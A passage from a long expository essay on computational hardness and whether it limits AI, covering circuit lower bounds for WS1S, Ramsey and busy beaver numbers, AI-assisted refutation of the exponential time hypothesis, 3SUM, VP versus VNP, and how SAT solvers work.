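4. Suppose that a small circuit could decide all the sentences. Feed the translator's output into it. The combined circuit would compute f with too few gates, which is impossible. After small losses for converting between types of gate, the deciding circuit must have more than 2^417 gates, which is more than 10^125.

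The sentences in step 2 are short because they refer to 2^420 gates without listing them, and the exponent, written in decimal, takes up only three symbols. Of the 610 symbols, 459 are fixed, 129 come mainly from writing x in decimal, and the remaining 22 depend on how many digits the number 430 has. Stockmeyer and Meyer also saved space with a trick that lets a long formula appear once instead of several times. They admit that the result would have been less striking with 610,000 symbols.

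Stockmeyer and Meyer compare the argument with the Berry paradox, which concerns the phrase "the least integer not nameable in fewer than nineteen syllables". The phrase has eighteen syllables, so it seems to name the integer it calls unnameable. The proof involves no paradox, because describing a function is different from computing it. A short WS1S formula can describe a function that no small circuit can compute.

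Greater intelligence can't overcome this bound, because it applies to every possible circuit of ordinary gates. Stockmeyer and Meyer show that even a circuit that uses random bits, and may be wrong up to a third of the time on any sentence, still needs more than 10^125 gates for sentences of up to 614 symbols. They had no numerical bound for quantum circuits, but they expected that one could be proved for inputs a few thousand symbols long.

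The bound has a large gap, which Stockmeyer and Meyer discuss, because it shows only that every smaller circuit gets at least one sentence wrong. They could strengthen this slightly, because a designer can patch a circuit by adding a table of the sentences it gets wrong. A circuit that errs on at most 10^121 sentences must therefore have at least 10^124 gates. But there are about 10^1097 strings of 610 symbols, so the provably hard sentences could be a tiny share of the total. The sentences in the proof are also about the circuit size of strange functions, which has no practical use. But engineers do use a program called MONA to decide WS1S sentences that help them check hardware and software designs.

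### Ramsey numbers

WS1S has a vast number of possible inputs of 610 symbols. Other questions are only a few symbols long, but the only known ways to answer them involve gigantic searches. Ramsey theory, which studies how much disorder a system can contain before some order must appear, has many such questions. Macdonald (2026), in *Mathematicians are closing in on the hidden order inside chaos*, describes progress over most of the past century as frustratingly slow.

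Any group of six people includes three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Five people are not enough to guarantee this. The Ramsey number R(r, s) is the smallest n for which every way of colouring the lines between n points red or blue produces r points joined entirely by red lines or s points joined entirely by blue ones. If red lines join people who know each other and blue lines join strangers, the example above shows that R(3,3) = 6.

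Brendan McKay and Stanisław Radziszowski established in 1995 that R(4,5) is 25, but the value of R(5,5) is still unknown. *An exact value for the Ramsey number R(K₅, K₅−e)* (Angeltveit, 2026) gives a range of 43 to 46, as does an October 2026 table in *A Computer-Assisted Proof that R(5,10;5,8)=21 for the Generalized Threshold Ramsey Number* (2026). Only four candidates remain, but 43 points have 903 lines between them, so there are 2^903, or about 10^272, ways to colour them. To prove that R(5,5) is 43, a mathematician would have to rule out all of those colourings.

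Mathematicians avoid checking colourings one by one. Angeltveit settled a slightly easier version of the problem, in which one of the two groups of five may have a line missing. The answer was known to be between 30 and 34, and he showed that it is 30. His programs didn't finish a few cases in a reasonable time, so he completed them with Kissat, a general-purpose SAT solver.

AI has made progress on Ramsey numbers in 2026, mostly by raising lower bounds. In March, *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) improved nine of these bounds with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models write and refine programs. It raised the lower bound on R(4,20) from 234 to 237. By August, *Ramsey number R(4, 20) ≥ 252* (2026) had raised it to 252.

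In October, *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (Cremer, 2026) raised the lower bound on R(6,8) from 134 to 135 and on R(8,10) from 343 to 345. OpenAI's coding agent Codex wrote and ran the search programs under Cremer's guidance. For R(8,10), Codex started with a published colouring of 342 points and added another point, which created 10,146 forbidden groups, then removed them all in about half an hour. The first improvement came less than two hours after Cremer asked the agent for one.

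A lower bound is easier to prove than an upper bound because it requires only one good colouring, while an upper bound requires a proof that no good colouring exists. Cremer's checking programs each took less than ten seconds per colouring. The best upper bounds Cremer lists are 423 for R(6,8) and 4,402 for R(8,10), so the exact values are still far from being determined.

### Busy beaver numbers

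A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. When started on a blank tape, some Turing machines eventually stop and others run forever. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any machine with n internal states and two symbols takes before stopping.

No algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, it would solve the halting problem, since any n-state machine still running after BB(n) steps will never stop. But each value is a definite number, and mathematicians have found the first five: 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. The five-state machine that holds the record was known by 1989, but nobody proved until 2024 that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping.

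The sixth value is far larger. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), a lower bound from 2022 was already so large that its digits would outnumber the atoms in the cosmos. *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large*, by Aaronson, reports two improvements by a contributor known as mxdys. The first is an exponential tower of ten million tens. The second, which followed within days, is a tower whose height is itself too large to write out. Running six-state machines to see whether they stop is therefore hopeless in general, so researchers have to prove how the machines behave instead.

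There are 2.32 × 10^17 possible six-state machines. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 1,094 remained undecided by August 2026. A list dated 30 October on BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* page has 608 undecided machines, counting equivalent machines once. According to the wiki's September newsletter, *TMBR* (2026), the number of machines decided that month clearly increased, largely because of AI solvers.

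One of the undecided machines, Antihydra, shows what the remaining difficulty is like. Dos Santos and colleagues give an exact description of it in terms of two counters, a and b, which begin at 0 and 4:

- If b is an even number 2k, add 2 to a and change b to 3k + 2.
- If b is an odd number 2k + 1 and a is above 0, subtract 1 from a and change b to 3k + 3.
- If b is odd and a is 0, stop.

The pair (a, b) goes from (0, 4) to (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36) and so on. If odd and even values of b turn up about equally often, a rises by 0.5 per round on average, so it should keep moving away from zero. Antihydra almost certainly runs forever, but nobody has proved it. Its rules resemble those in the Collatz conjecture, a well-known unsolved problem in which you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd.

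Dos Santos and colleagues built a system based on Google's Gemini models that looks for descriptions of this kind. It simulates a machine, proposes rules for its behaviour, and proves them in the proof checker Lean. For eleven six-state machines with no earlier documented analysis, it reduced the question of whether the machine stops to a question in arithmetic. Those questions are still open, but they make it clearer what stands in the way of an answer.

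Some obstacles of this kind may be permanent. Dos Santos and colleagues cite a conjecture by Aaronson that standard set theory without the axiom of choice cannot determine BB(20). Whether this is also true of BB(6) is speculation.

### Short questions with hidden structure

A single question is never hard when hardness is measured by circuit size. "Is R(5,5) equal to 43?" has one correct answer, and a circuit that always gives that answer needs only a gate or two. The difficult part is finding out which answer is right. Checking all 10^272 colourings is one crude method, and nobody has proved that every method must take a lot of computation.

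Designing a drug is also difficult in this way. A chemist can state the task in a line, such as finding a safe molecule that blocks a certain enzyme. Chemists often estimate that there are around 10^60 molecules of roughly the right size, but a chemist who knows the shape of the enzyme's active site can dismiss nearly all of them at once. The task is hard because chemists have to learn so much about the enzyme and the rest of the body, some of it only by experiment. No natural n grows as the task gets harder, so a growth rate does not describe the difficulty.

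In mathematics, thought alone can be enough to solve a hard problem. The cycle double cover conjecture states that every network that stays connected when any one line is removed has a collection of loops that together use every line exactly twice. Mathematicians had tried to prove it for more than half a century before an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeded in July 2026. Howlett (2026), in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, quotes the Princeton mathematician Noga Alon, who called the conjecture well known and was surprised that the proof was so short. A blind search through strings of symbols is as impossible now as it was before July, but the problem became easy to settle because the model found the right idea.

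Insight might make a search unnecessary for Ramsey numbers and Antihydra, but not for the WS1S problem, because the theorem covers every circuit, including those nobody has thought of. The size of a search is strong evidence of difficulty only if there is some reason to think that a search is unavoidable.

### Whether real instances are large enough

To apply premise 1 to a task, one needs to know the size at which the task occurs and how much computation the best method needs at that size. Neither follows from the task's complexity class. The premise is false for a courier with 20 stops, because an exact answer takes less than a second. The Held–Karp method is impractical for a planner with thousands of stops, but an exact answer may still be possible, since the record for an exact solution is 85,900 cities.

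Premise 1 holds for WS1S, since no computer that fits in the universe could handle every sentence of 610 symbols. Stockmeyer and Meyer believed that most other exponential lower bounds would yield similar results, which would make hardness at small sizes common among problems that provably need exponential time. Most of the NP-hard problems in arguments about AI, such as scheduling and routing, are not known to need exponential time. For those, the case for premise 1 rests on how slow today's algorithms are at the sizes people need, so a better algorithm could change it.

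## What has been proved about hardness, and what AI changed in 2026

Premise 2 of the argument is that certain problems need exponential time, whatever the algorithm. Mathematicians have proved this for some problems, but have only conjectured it for most of those that come up in debates about AI, such as scheduling and routing. In October 2026, AI models refuted the best-known conjecture of this kind. The table sorts the main claims by what supports them.

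| Claim | What it rests on | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chess on n × n boards has no polynomial-time algorithm | Time hierarchy theorem | Proved |
| SAT and the travelling salesman problem have no polynomial-time algorithm | P ≠ NP | Open |
| 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps, for some c above zero | Exponential time hypothesis (ETH) | False |
| No algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^0.99) steps, or with any other fixed power below 1 | Satisfiability hypothesis | Open |
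| Finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero takes about n^2 steps | 3SUM hypothesis | False |

### What theorists can prove outright

In 1965, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published a proof that, roughly, computers can solve more problems if they have more time. The proof of this result, called the time hierarchy theorem, uses the same trick as the proof that the halting problem is undecidable, but with a time limit.

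Let D be a program whose input is the text of another program, M. If the text is n symbols long, D runs M on M's own text for up to 2^n steps. D answers "no" if M answers "yes" within that time, and "yes" otherwise. D always finishes, and it takes exponential time.

Suppose some polynomial-time program Q always gave the same answers as D. A programmer could pad Q with comments until its text was so long that 2^n steps were more than enough for Q to finish. Given the padded text, D would run Q to the end and then give the opposite answer. Q and D would therefore disagree on that input, so no polynomial-time program can do what D does, and P and EXPTIME are different classes.

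Because generalised chess is EXPTIME-complete, a polynomial-time algorithm for it could be used to solve D's problem in polynomial time, which is impossible. No future discovery, by a human or an AI, can change this. The bound may still be weak for positions of moderate size, because a reduction can make the input longer. If a reduction turned inputs of length n into chess positions of length n^3, the theorem would guarantee only that positions of length 1,000 need about 2^10 steps, or roughly a thousand.

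The proven lower bounds for NP-complete problems are far weaker. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了*, 2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow in June advised people hoping to settle P versus NP to start by proving something much easier, that no algorithm solves SAT in n^2 steps, and said they would fail at that too.

### Conjectures stronger than P ≠ NP

If P ≠ NP, no NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, but this would not show that any of them needs exponential time. For example, an algorithm that takes n^(log₂ n) steps is slower than polynomial, but at n = 100 it needs only about 2 × 10^13 steps, which the machine in the earlier tables would finish in about 20 microseconds. An algorithm that takes 2^n steps would need about 10^30.

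Premise 2 therefore needs a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed one, the exponential time hypothesis, in 1999. It concerns k-SAT, in which each clause has at most k terms. In the journal version (Impagliazzo and Paturi, 2001), they define s_k as the smallest number δ such that algorithms can solve k-SAT with n variables in about 2^(δn) steps, or get arbitrarily close to that. The hypothesis is that s_3 is greater than zero.

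Researchers had been lowering the upper limit on s_3 for decades. According to *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026), an algorithm from 1985 takes about 1.618^n steps, which puts s_3 at 0.694 or less. The 1.307^n method lowered the limit to 0.386. ETH predicted that the limit would stop falling somewhere above zero.

The strong exponential time hypothesis (SETH) says that s_k approaches 1 as k grows, so for long clauses no algorithm is much faster than trying every assignment. SETH implies ETH, and some specialists always doubted SETH. The speaker in *On the Strong Exponential*, an undated talk from before the refutation, believed it was false but called this the minority opinion.

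Theorists used both hypotheses to prove limits on how fast other algorithms could be. One example is finding k people who are all friends with one another in a network of n people. Trying every group of k takes about n^k steps. A cleverer method might have a smaller exponent, but if ETH were true, the exponent would still grow at least in proportion to k, as Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026).

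### The refutation of ETH

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted ETH, and Anthropic soon released a refutation of its own. OpenAI's algorithm decides whether a k-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses has a satisfying assignment, and also counts how many it has. For any fixed k, its running time is

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent is a constant times n divided by √(log n) / (log log n). This divisor grows very slowly but without limit, so for any constant c > 0, the exponent is below cn once n is large enough. Therefore s_k is zero for every k, and both ETH and SETH are false. OpenAI also published a proof, written in the proof checker Lean, of a slightly weaker bound that still refutes ETH.

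Simpler proofs followed quickly. The theorists Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted one within days, aiming for clarity instead of the best bound. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes an elementary 18-page proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in late November. Mazor and Pass used ChatGPT extensively to explore the problem, but the main ideas were their own.

*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains the main idea with a small example. Counting a formula's solutions is much easier when the formula splits into parts that share no variables. If 100 variables fall into two unconnected halves, one can count the solutions of each half and multiply the counts, trying 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. The variables in a hard formula are too closely connected by its clauses to be separated this way. OpenAI's algorithm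 therefore alters the formula by an amount T, chosen so that the formula nearly splits at certain values of T, and works back from those values to the original formula at T = 0.

Take the formula "(x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃)", writing 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression a + b − ab equals 1 if "a or b" is true and 0 if it is false. Multiplying the expressions for the two clauses and adding up the results over all eight assignments gives 5, the number of solutions. The clauses share x₂, so the formula does not split. The shortcut has three steps:

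1. In the second clause only, replace x₂ with (1 − T)x₂ + Tx₃. The total over the eight assignments becomes 5 − 2T.
2. Set T = 1. The second clause now reads "x₃ or x₃", so the clauses have no variable in common. The first has three solutions and the second has one, which gives a total of 3 × 1 = 3.
3. Find the slope of the line at T = 1, which is −2. Moving back to T = 0 along the line raises the total from 3 to 5.

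In a large formula, the total is a polynomial in T of high degree, and no single value of T removes every link. The algorithm divides the variables into groups and allows a clause to depend on other groups only through a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. It then tries every combination of summary values. It also needs the polynomial's slope and higher rates of change at each chosen T, which take a lot of computation because the formula splits only at exactly that T.

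Smaller groups are quicker to search but need more summaries, and using fewer values of T means calculating more rates of change. OpenAI's construction keeps the total work below 2^(cn) for every c > 0 by making each group a smaller fraction of the variables as their number grows. This method's exponent is slightly larger than that of the main bound, which comes from a method in an appendix that combines small tables of numbers along a network.

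Dias and Lima also show that the version in the example could never lead to a polynomial-time algorithm. Under their assumptions about how it does each calculation, it almost always takes at least 2^(c√n) steps, for some c above zero, on random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable. Their proof does not cover the method in the appendix, which works differently.

### The size at which the new algorithm pays off

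The O in the exponent leaves a constant unspecified. The next table shows the exponent as a share of n in the most optimistic simple case, where the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. The share is 1 for exhaustive search and 0.386 for the 1.307^n method.

| Number of variables | Exponent as a share of n |
|---|---|
| 2^16 (65,536) | 1 |
| 2^64 | 0.75 |
| 2^256 | 0.5 |
| 2^560 | 0.386 |
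| 2^65,536 | 0.0625 |

Even under these generous assumptions, the new algorithm becomes as fast as the 1.307^n method only at about 2^560 variables, or 4 × 10^168. The observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write such a formula down.

The real constant, which OpenAI did not state, is much worse. Dias and Lima worked it out from the proof in the appendix. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the proof guarantees a saving over exhaustive search only when the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits.

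The algorithm first tests whether its input is large enough for the new method to apply, and if not, it tries every assignment. *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, a note by Szeider dated 27 October 2026, calculates that the algorithm that attains the main bound tries every assignment on all inputs with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with 39,457 digits. Dias and Lima's figure is higher because the new method could start at Szeider's threshold without yet having a proven advantage.

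ETH's refutation is thus a galactic algorithm. It settles a question about what happens as n grows without limit, but it saves no time on any formula that a person or an AI will ever encounter. Researchers sometimes follow an impractical algorithm with a practical one. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan gave the first polynomial-time method for linear programming, which businesses use to allocate resources. It was too slow to compete with older methods, but in 1984 Narendra Karmarkar found one that was fast enough. The first deterministic polynomial-time test for prime numbers, which appeared in 2002, has had no such practical successor, and programmers still use older randomised tests because they are much faster.

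### Problems that do not benefit

The refutation also applies to problems that reduce to k-SAT without many extra variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) lists several, including the independent set problem, which is finding the largest group of points in a network with no two joined.

The algorithm gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem or for Subset Sum, which asks whether some of n given numbers add up to a target. Fortnow explains on the Computational Complexity blog that the reductions from these problems to 3-SAT create too many variables. The best exact methods still take roughly 2^n steps for the travelling salesman problem with n cities and 2^(n/2) for Subset Sum.

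Extra variables can make a formula much slower to solve than the original problem. A simple way to turn a 20-city tour into a formula is to use a variable for each statement of the form "city i is the jth stop". That makes 400 variables, before counting any needed for the distances. The 1.307^n method could take 10^46 steps on 400 variables, whereas the Held–Karp method solves the original problem in under half a second. A more compact encoding writes each city's position in binary and needs about n log n variables for n cities. The new bound is then worse than 2^n, because the extra factor of log n outweighs the saving of about √log n. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* describes the same obstacle for problems in which the chosen points must form a connected network.

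Getting comparable speedups for every problem in NP would require solving 3-SAT in 2^(n^o(1)) steps, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. Fortnow writes that OpenAI's algorithm comes nowhere close to that.

### A replacement for ETH

Theorists had proved hundreds of lower bounds by assuming ETH. Its refutation removed the reason for believing those bounds, although they could still be true. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) shows that most of them can be proved from an older and weaker conjecture instead.

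In 1990, Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed the satisfiability hypothesis (SH), that no algorithm solves SAT in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, where L is the length of the formula. Brunner and colleagues prove that replacing SAT with 3-SAT, and L with the number of variables n, gives an equivalent hypothesis. An algorithm that runs in 2^(n/√log n) steps would not contradict SH, because n/√log n eventually exceeds n^(1−ε) for every fixed ε > 0.

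Suppose a polynomial-time reduction turns 3-SAT formulas of size s into instances of another problem of size about s^b. If SH is true, no algorithm solves that problem in 2^(L^(1/b − ε)) steps on inputs of length L, for any ε > 0. For example, b is 1 for deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the n points of a network so that no two joined points match. ETH gives a bound of 2^(cn) for this problem, and SH gives a slightly lower one, with an exponent such as n^0.99 or n^0.999. For finding a route through every point of a network drawn without crossing lines, b is 2, so the exponent is close to √n under either hypothesis. When n is 1,000, n^0.99 is 933, so an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps would be no more usable than one that takes 2^n. Like ETH, though, SH doesn't imply a bound for any particular n.

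The case for SH, much like the old case for ETH, is that nobody has found a faster algorithm. The result that refuted ETH did not refute SH, but it came close. If a later algorithm reduced the exponent to n^0.9, SH would be false too, and Brunner and colleagues already discuss still weaker hypotheses that could replace it.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

Two more hypotheses were disproved in October. They concern problems that computers already solve in polynomial time, so they don't bear directly on premise 2, but their failure is a reason for caution about conjectures of this kind.

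3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The standard algorithm takes about n^2 steps. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every two points in a network of n points, and the standard algorithms take about n^3 steps. Despite decades of work, nobody had lowered either exponent, and theorists used the assumption that nobody could to explain why they had not found faster algorithms for many other problems.

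Anthropic's model Claude found an algorithm that lowers the exponents for both 3SUM and APSP. Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, simplified and extended it, reaching n^1.9992 for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Both problems reduce to one about triangles in networks, which amounts to calculating selected entries of a product of two long, thin tables of numbers. Claude took a multiplication method from 1982 and removed the steps that contribute only to unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had earlier tried similar approaches with different algebraic identities and failed. In November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, found a different algorithm that also lowers the exponent for 3SUM.

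The savings are tiny. If the hidden constants were the same, the new 3SUM algorithm would do about 1.6% less work on a list of a billion numbers. It would halve the work only once the list reached 2^1,250 numbers.

Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, published an old draft about these conjectures there as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). Two years earlier he had listed his reasons for believing that 3SUM needs about n^2 steps: many people had tried and failed to do better, and it was his opinion. He wished for something like the theorem that SAT is NP-complete, which shows that a polynomial-time algorithm for SAT would put all of NP in P. He found that theorem more convincing evidence for P ≠ NP than the record of failed attempts, and he knew of nothing similar for 3SUM, APSP or ETH.

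All three conjectures have now been disproved. Another of Gasarch's favourites, the unique games conjecture, turned out to be true. He suggests replacing the 3SUM hypothesis with the conjecture that no algorithm solves 3SUM in fewer than n^1.5 steps, at least until an AI finds a faster one.

### Two lower bounds for arithmetic

AI models also proved lower bounds in 2026. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. It concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a 2 × 2 table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For larger tables, the determinant adds some products and subtracts others, while the permanent adds them all. If the table shows which workers can do which jobs, with a 1 for "can" and a 0 for "can't", the permanent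 is the number of ways to give every worker a different job.

The number of products in the determinant and the permanent grows faster than exponentially with n, but the determinant can still be computed in polynomial time. Valiant conjectured that the permanent cannot, at least by algebraic circuits, which can only add and multiply. According to Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) in Computational Complexity, Anthropic's proof shows that such a circuit needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations to compute the permanent, for some c above zero. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. Aaronson notes in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs end with diagonalisation, which is also used to prove the time hierarchy theorem.

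The bound is larger than any polynomial but far below exponential. With base-2 logarithms and c = 1, it equals n raised to the power (log₂ n)^(1/3), which exceeds n^3 only when n is above 2^27, or about 134 million. The best known method takes about 2^n steps, so the number of steps actually needed could lie anywhere in the wide range between the bound and 2^n.

Ordinary programs can also do things that algebraic circuits cannot, such as inspecting the individual digits of a number or comparing two values to decide what to do next. Fortnow stresses that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary circuits, and that VP ≠ VNP doesn't rule out a polynomial-time program for the permanent. As an example of the difference, he notes that deciding whether a simple logic circuit ever outputs "true" is NP-complete, but there is a fast randomised test for whether an algebraic circuit of the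 kind Valiant studied computes anything other than zero.

On 24 November 2026 OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 2.25. The school method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes n^3 multiplications, and researchers had spent more than half a century reducing the exponent. The best known exponent was 2.371 in August, and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. The November proof shows that it can go no lower. Gasarch reports in Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that any arithmetic circuit needs at least n^2.25/2 multiplications or divisions.

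Unlike most lower bounds, this one has an explicit constant. For n = 10,000, it shows that at least 500 million multiplications or divisions are necessary, while the school method uses a trillion multiplications. The bound applies only to arithmetic circuits, and nobody has proved a similar one for circuits that work on individual bits. Gasarch expects that it holds for those too and that a proof will take a long time, though he also advises waiting 35 days. The result does not support premise 2, because n^2.25 is polynomial.

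### P versus NP

P versus NP was still open on 28 November, when Basu and Sabin reported rumours of unpublished AI results. Fortnow and the theorist Scott Aaronson drew nearly opposite lessons from that week's proofs. On 24 November, Fortnow wrote on Computational Complexity that settling the question "remains far out of reach for man or machine", because VP ≠ VNP gives no method for dealing with the full power of ordinary computation. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

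Aaronson and Fortnow may differ partly because Aaronson had seen the matrix multiplication result, which came out after Fortnow's post. It impressed him because he had never expected a lower bound of that kind to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. But he argues from the pace of recent discoveries and doesn't describe a route to a proof. Fortnow's objection still applies to both November results, since each covers only arithmetic. Theorems from 1975, 1994 and 2008, listed by 凤凰网, also show that whole families of proof methods cannot settle P versus NP. Fortnow better explains what is missing, but after the results of autumn 2026 it would be rash to infer that a proof is many years away.

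Both men expect P ≠ NP. Aaronson had put the probability at 97%, lowered it to 95% after the refutation of ETH, and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. The refutation had to lower his estimate, because P = NP would imply ETH is false. Someone who had given P = NP a 3% chance and ETH an 80% chance should have raised the chance of P = NP to 15% if they learned only that ETH was false. Aaronson's smaller change would make sense if he already had more doubts about ETH, or if he thought such a narrow refutation was only weak evidence for P = NP.

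A proof that P ≠ NP might change little in practice. Most researchers already assume it, and SAT solvers would run as fast as before. The theorem by itself would not show that any NP-complete problem takes exponential time, or that any particular instance is hard.

A proof that P = NP could also leave practice unchanged, if the algorithm took n^100 steps or had a gigantic constant factor. In the early 1970s, Leonid Levin showed how to write a program that would find satisfying assignments in polynomial time if P = NP. It runs every possible program side by side, giving shorter ones a larger share of the time, and checks each output until one satisfies the formula. If a fast program exists, Levin's method is slower by only a constant factor, but for a fast program 1,000 bits long, that factor is about 2^1,000. Anyone could write Levin's program today, but it would be too slow to use whether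 or not P = NP. A proof that came with a practical algorithm, however, would transform planning and design and break most encryption.

### How much of premise 2 is left

In Computational Complexity's *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (2016), Fortnow defended the use of strong assumptions. He admitted that nobody could be completely confident in SETH and similar conjectures, but argued that computer scientists were unlikely to disprove them in the near future, so they still indicated that the problems in question were extremely hard. SETH lasted another ten years, so his forecast was reasonable. He treated hardness as a matter of what researchers were likely to achieve, and AI models have since changed how fast researchers can work.

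Premise 2 has been proved for EXPTIME-complete problems such as generalised chess, provided that "exponential" includes growth rates like 2^(n^c) with a small c. 3-SAT and the independent set problem do not need 2^(cn) steps. It is plausible but unproven that they need nearly that many. The travelling salesman problem could still need 2^(cn) steps, since the best exact method takes about 2^n.

None of this changes the earlier arithmetic for formulas small enough to fit in a computer. The 1.307^n method is still faster than the new algorithm on all of them, so a computer 1,000 times faster still adds only about 26 variables to the largest formula it is guaranteed to solve. An argument that uses premise 2 only to describe today's algorithms is unaffected.

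The premise is now weaker as a claim about undiscovered algorithms. For NP-hard problems, the main evidence for it was that capable people had tried for decades and failed, and in a single month AI models overturned three conjectures with that kind of support. None of the three algorithms saves much computation at practical input sizes. The 2026 results are good evidence that AI can find algorithms experts had missed, but not yet evidence that it can make hard instances of NP-hard problems practical to solve.

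## Worst cases and the cases that occur

Premise 3 is that the instances people meet in practice are as hard as the worst ones of the same size. In sorting, typical instances can be much easier than the worst ones. Gwern compares merge sort, which never needs more than about n log n steps, with Quicksort, which can need about n^2. On a million names, Quicksort's worst case is hundreds of billions of steps, but bad orderings are so rare that it usually finishes before merge sort. An attacker who knows how the program works can still give it a bad ordering.

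Sorting is easy even in the worst case. Among NP-hard problems, SAT provides the best evidence on premise 3, because engineers solve huge numbers of real formulas and researchers have compared solvers for decades.

### How a SAT solver works

Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning. Suppose a program has to choose which of five software packages, A to E, to install on a computer, under these rules:

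- A and C together need D.
- C and D together need E.
- D and E clash.
- The user needs B or C.
- B needs C or E.

Each rule is a clause. The first, for example, is "not A, or not C, or D". A solver might proceed as follows.

1. **Guess.** No rule settles anything yet, so the solver guesses that A is true (install it), then B, then C.
2. **Propagate.** With A and C true, the first rule makes D true, and the second then makes E true. But D and E clash, so the solver has reached a conflict.
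3. **Learn.** The solver traces the conflict back to its causes. E followed from C and D, and D followed from A and C, so A and C can never go together. The solver adds a new clause, "not A, or not C".
4. **Go back.** B played no part in the conflict, so the solver undoes the guesses about both C and B and keeps only A. The new clause now makes C false. The remaining rules make B true, E true and D false, which is a solution.
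5. **Restart.** On a large formula, the solver regularly drops all its guesses and starts again, keeping the clauses it has learned and favouring variables that appeared in recent conflicts.

One failed attempt ruled out 8 of the 32 possible assignments, because the new clause excludes every assignment with both A and C true. If a solver reaches a conflict without guessing, the formula has no solution, and the learned clauses provide a proof that another program can check.

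### What solvers can and cannot do

Solvers handle some formulas with millions of variables and clauses, as Green, Le Goues and Brown (2026) note in *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization*. These formulas come from tasks such as checking that two circuits do the same thing or that a program has no errors. For a 3-SAT formula with a million variables, the worst-case bound of 1.307^n has more than 116,000 digits, so it is useless for predicting how long such formulas take.

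Solvers still fail on many formulas of practical size. The annual SAT Competition collects challenging formulas, partly from its entrants. In 2025, the winner of the main track solved 327 of the 400 formulas within 5,000 seconds each (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025).

The 2026 results show roughly how much extra computing helps. *Our FLoC 2026* (2026), a report by SAtRes, a German research group that took part, lists 276 solved formulas for the best solver on one processor core and 301 for the group's own solver on 800 cores. The 800-core solver had only 200 seconds per formula, but that still gave it 32 times as much processor time, and it solved 9% more formulas. The comparison is rough because parallel solvers waste some of their processor time. Still, the result resembles the pattern behind the argument that hard problems limit AI, in which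 large increases in computing bring small gains.

A formula's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to solve. By the pigeonhole principle, 11 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only 10. The formula for this problem has 110 variables, one for each pairing of a pigeon with a hole, and 561 clauses. A solver that relies on clause learning alone typically becomes impractically slow well before 20 pigeons, where the formula has only 380 variables.

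The reason is that solvers derive each learned clause by resolution, which combines two clauses when one contains a variable and the other contains its negation. In the package example, "not D, or not E" and "not C, or not D, or E" combine to give "not C, or not D". Armin Haken proved in 1985 that even the shortest proof of the pigeonhole principle using only resolution grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. A clause-learning solver has to produce such a proof, so it takes exponential time even with better guesses.

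But a child can see by counting that 11 pigeons don't fit in 10 holes, so the pigeonhole formulas are hard only for a certain kind of method. Green and colleagues give another example, formulas that specify whether the number of true variables in various groups is odd or even. Clause learning can take exponential time on these, while the method schoolchildren use for simultaneous equations solves them in polynomial time. Running the fastest available solver on each formula would have beaten the winner of every SAT Competition so far. An instance supports premise 3 only if it is hard for every method, and a single solver's failure is weak evidence of that.

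### Record tours

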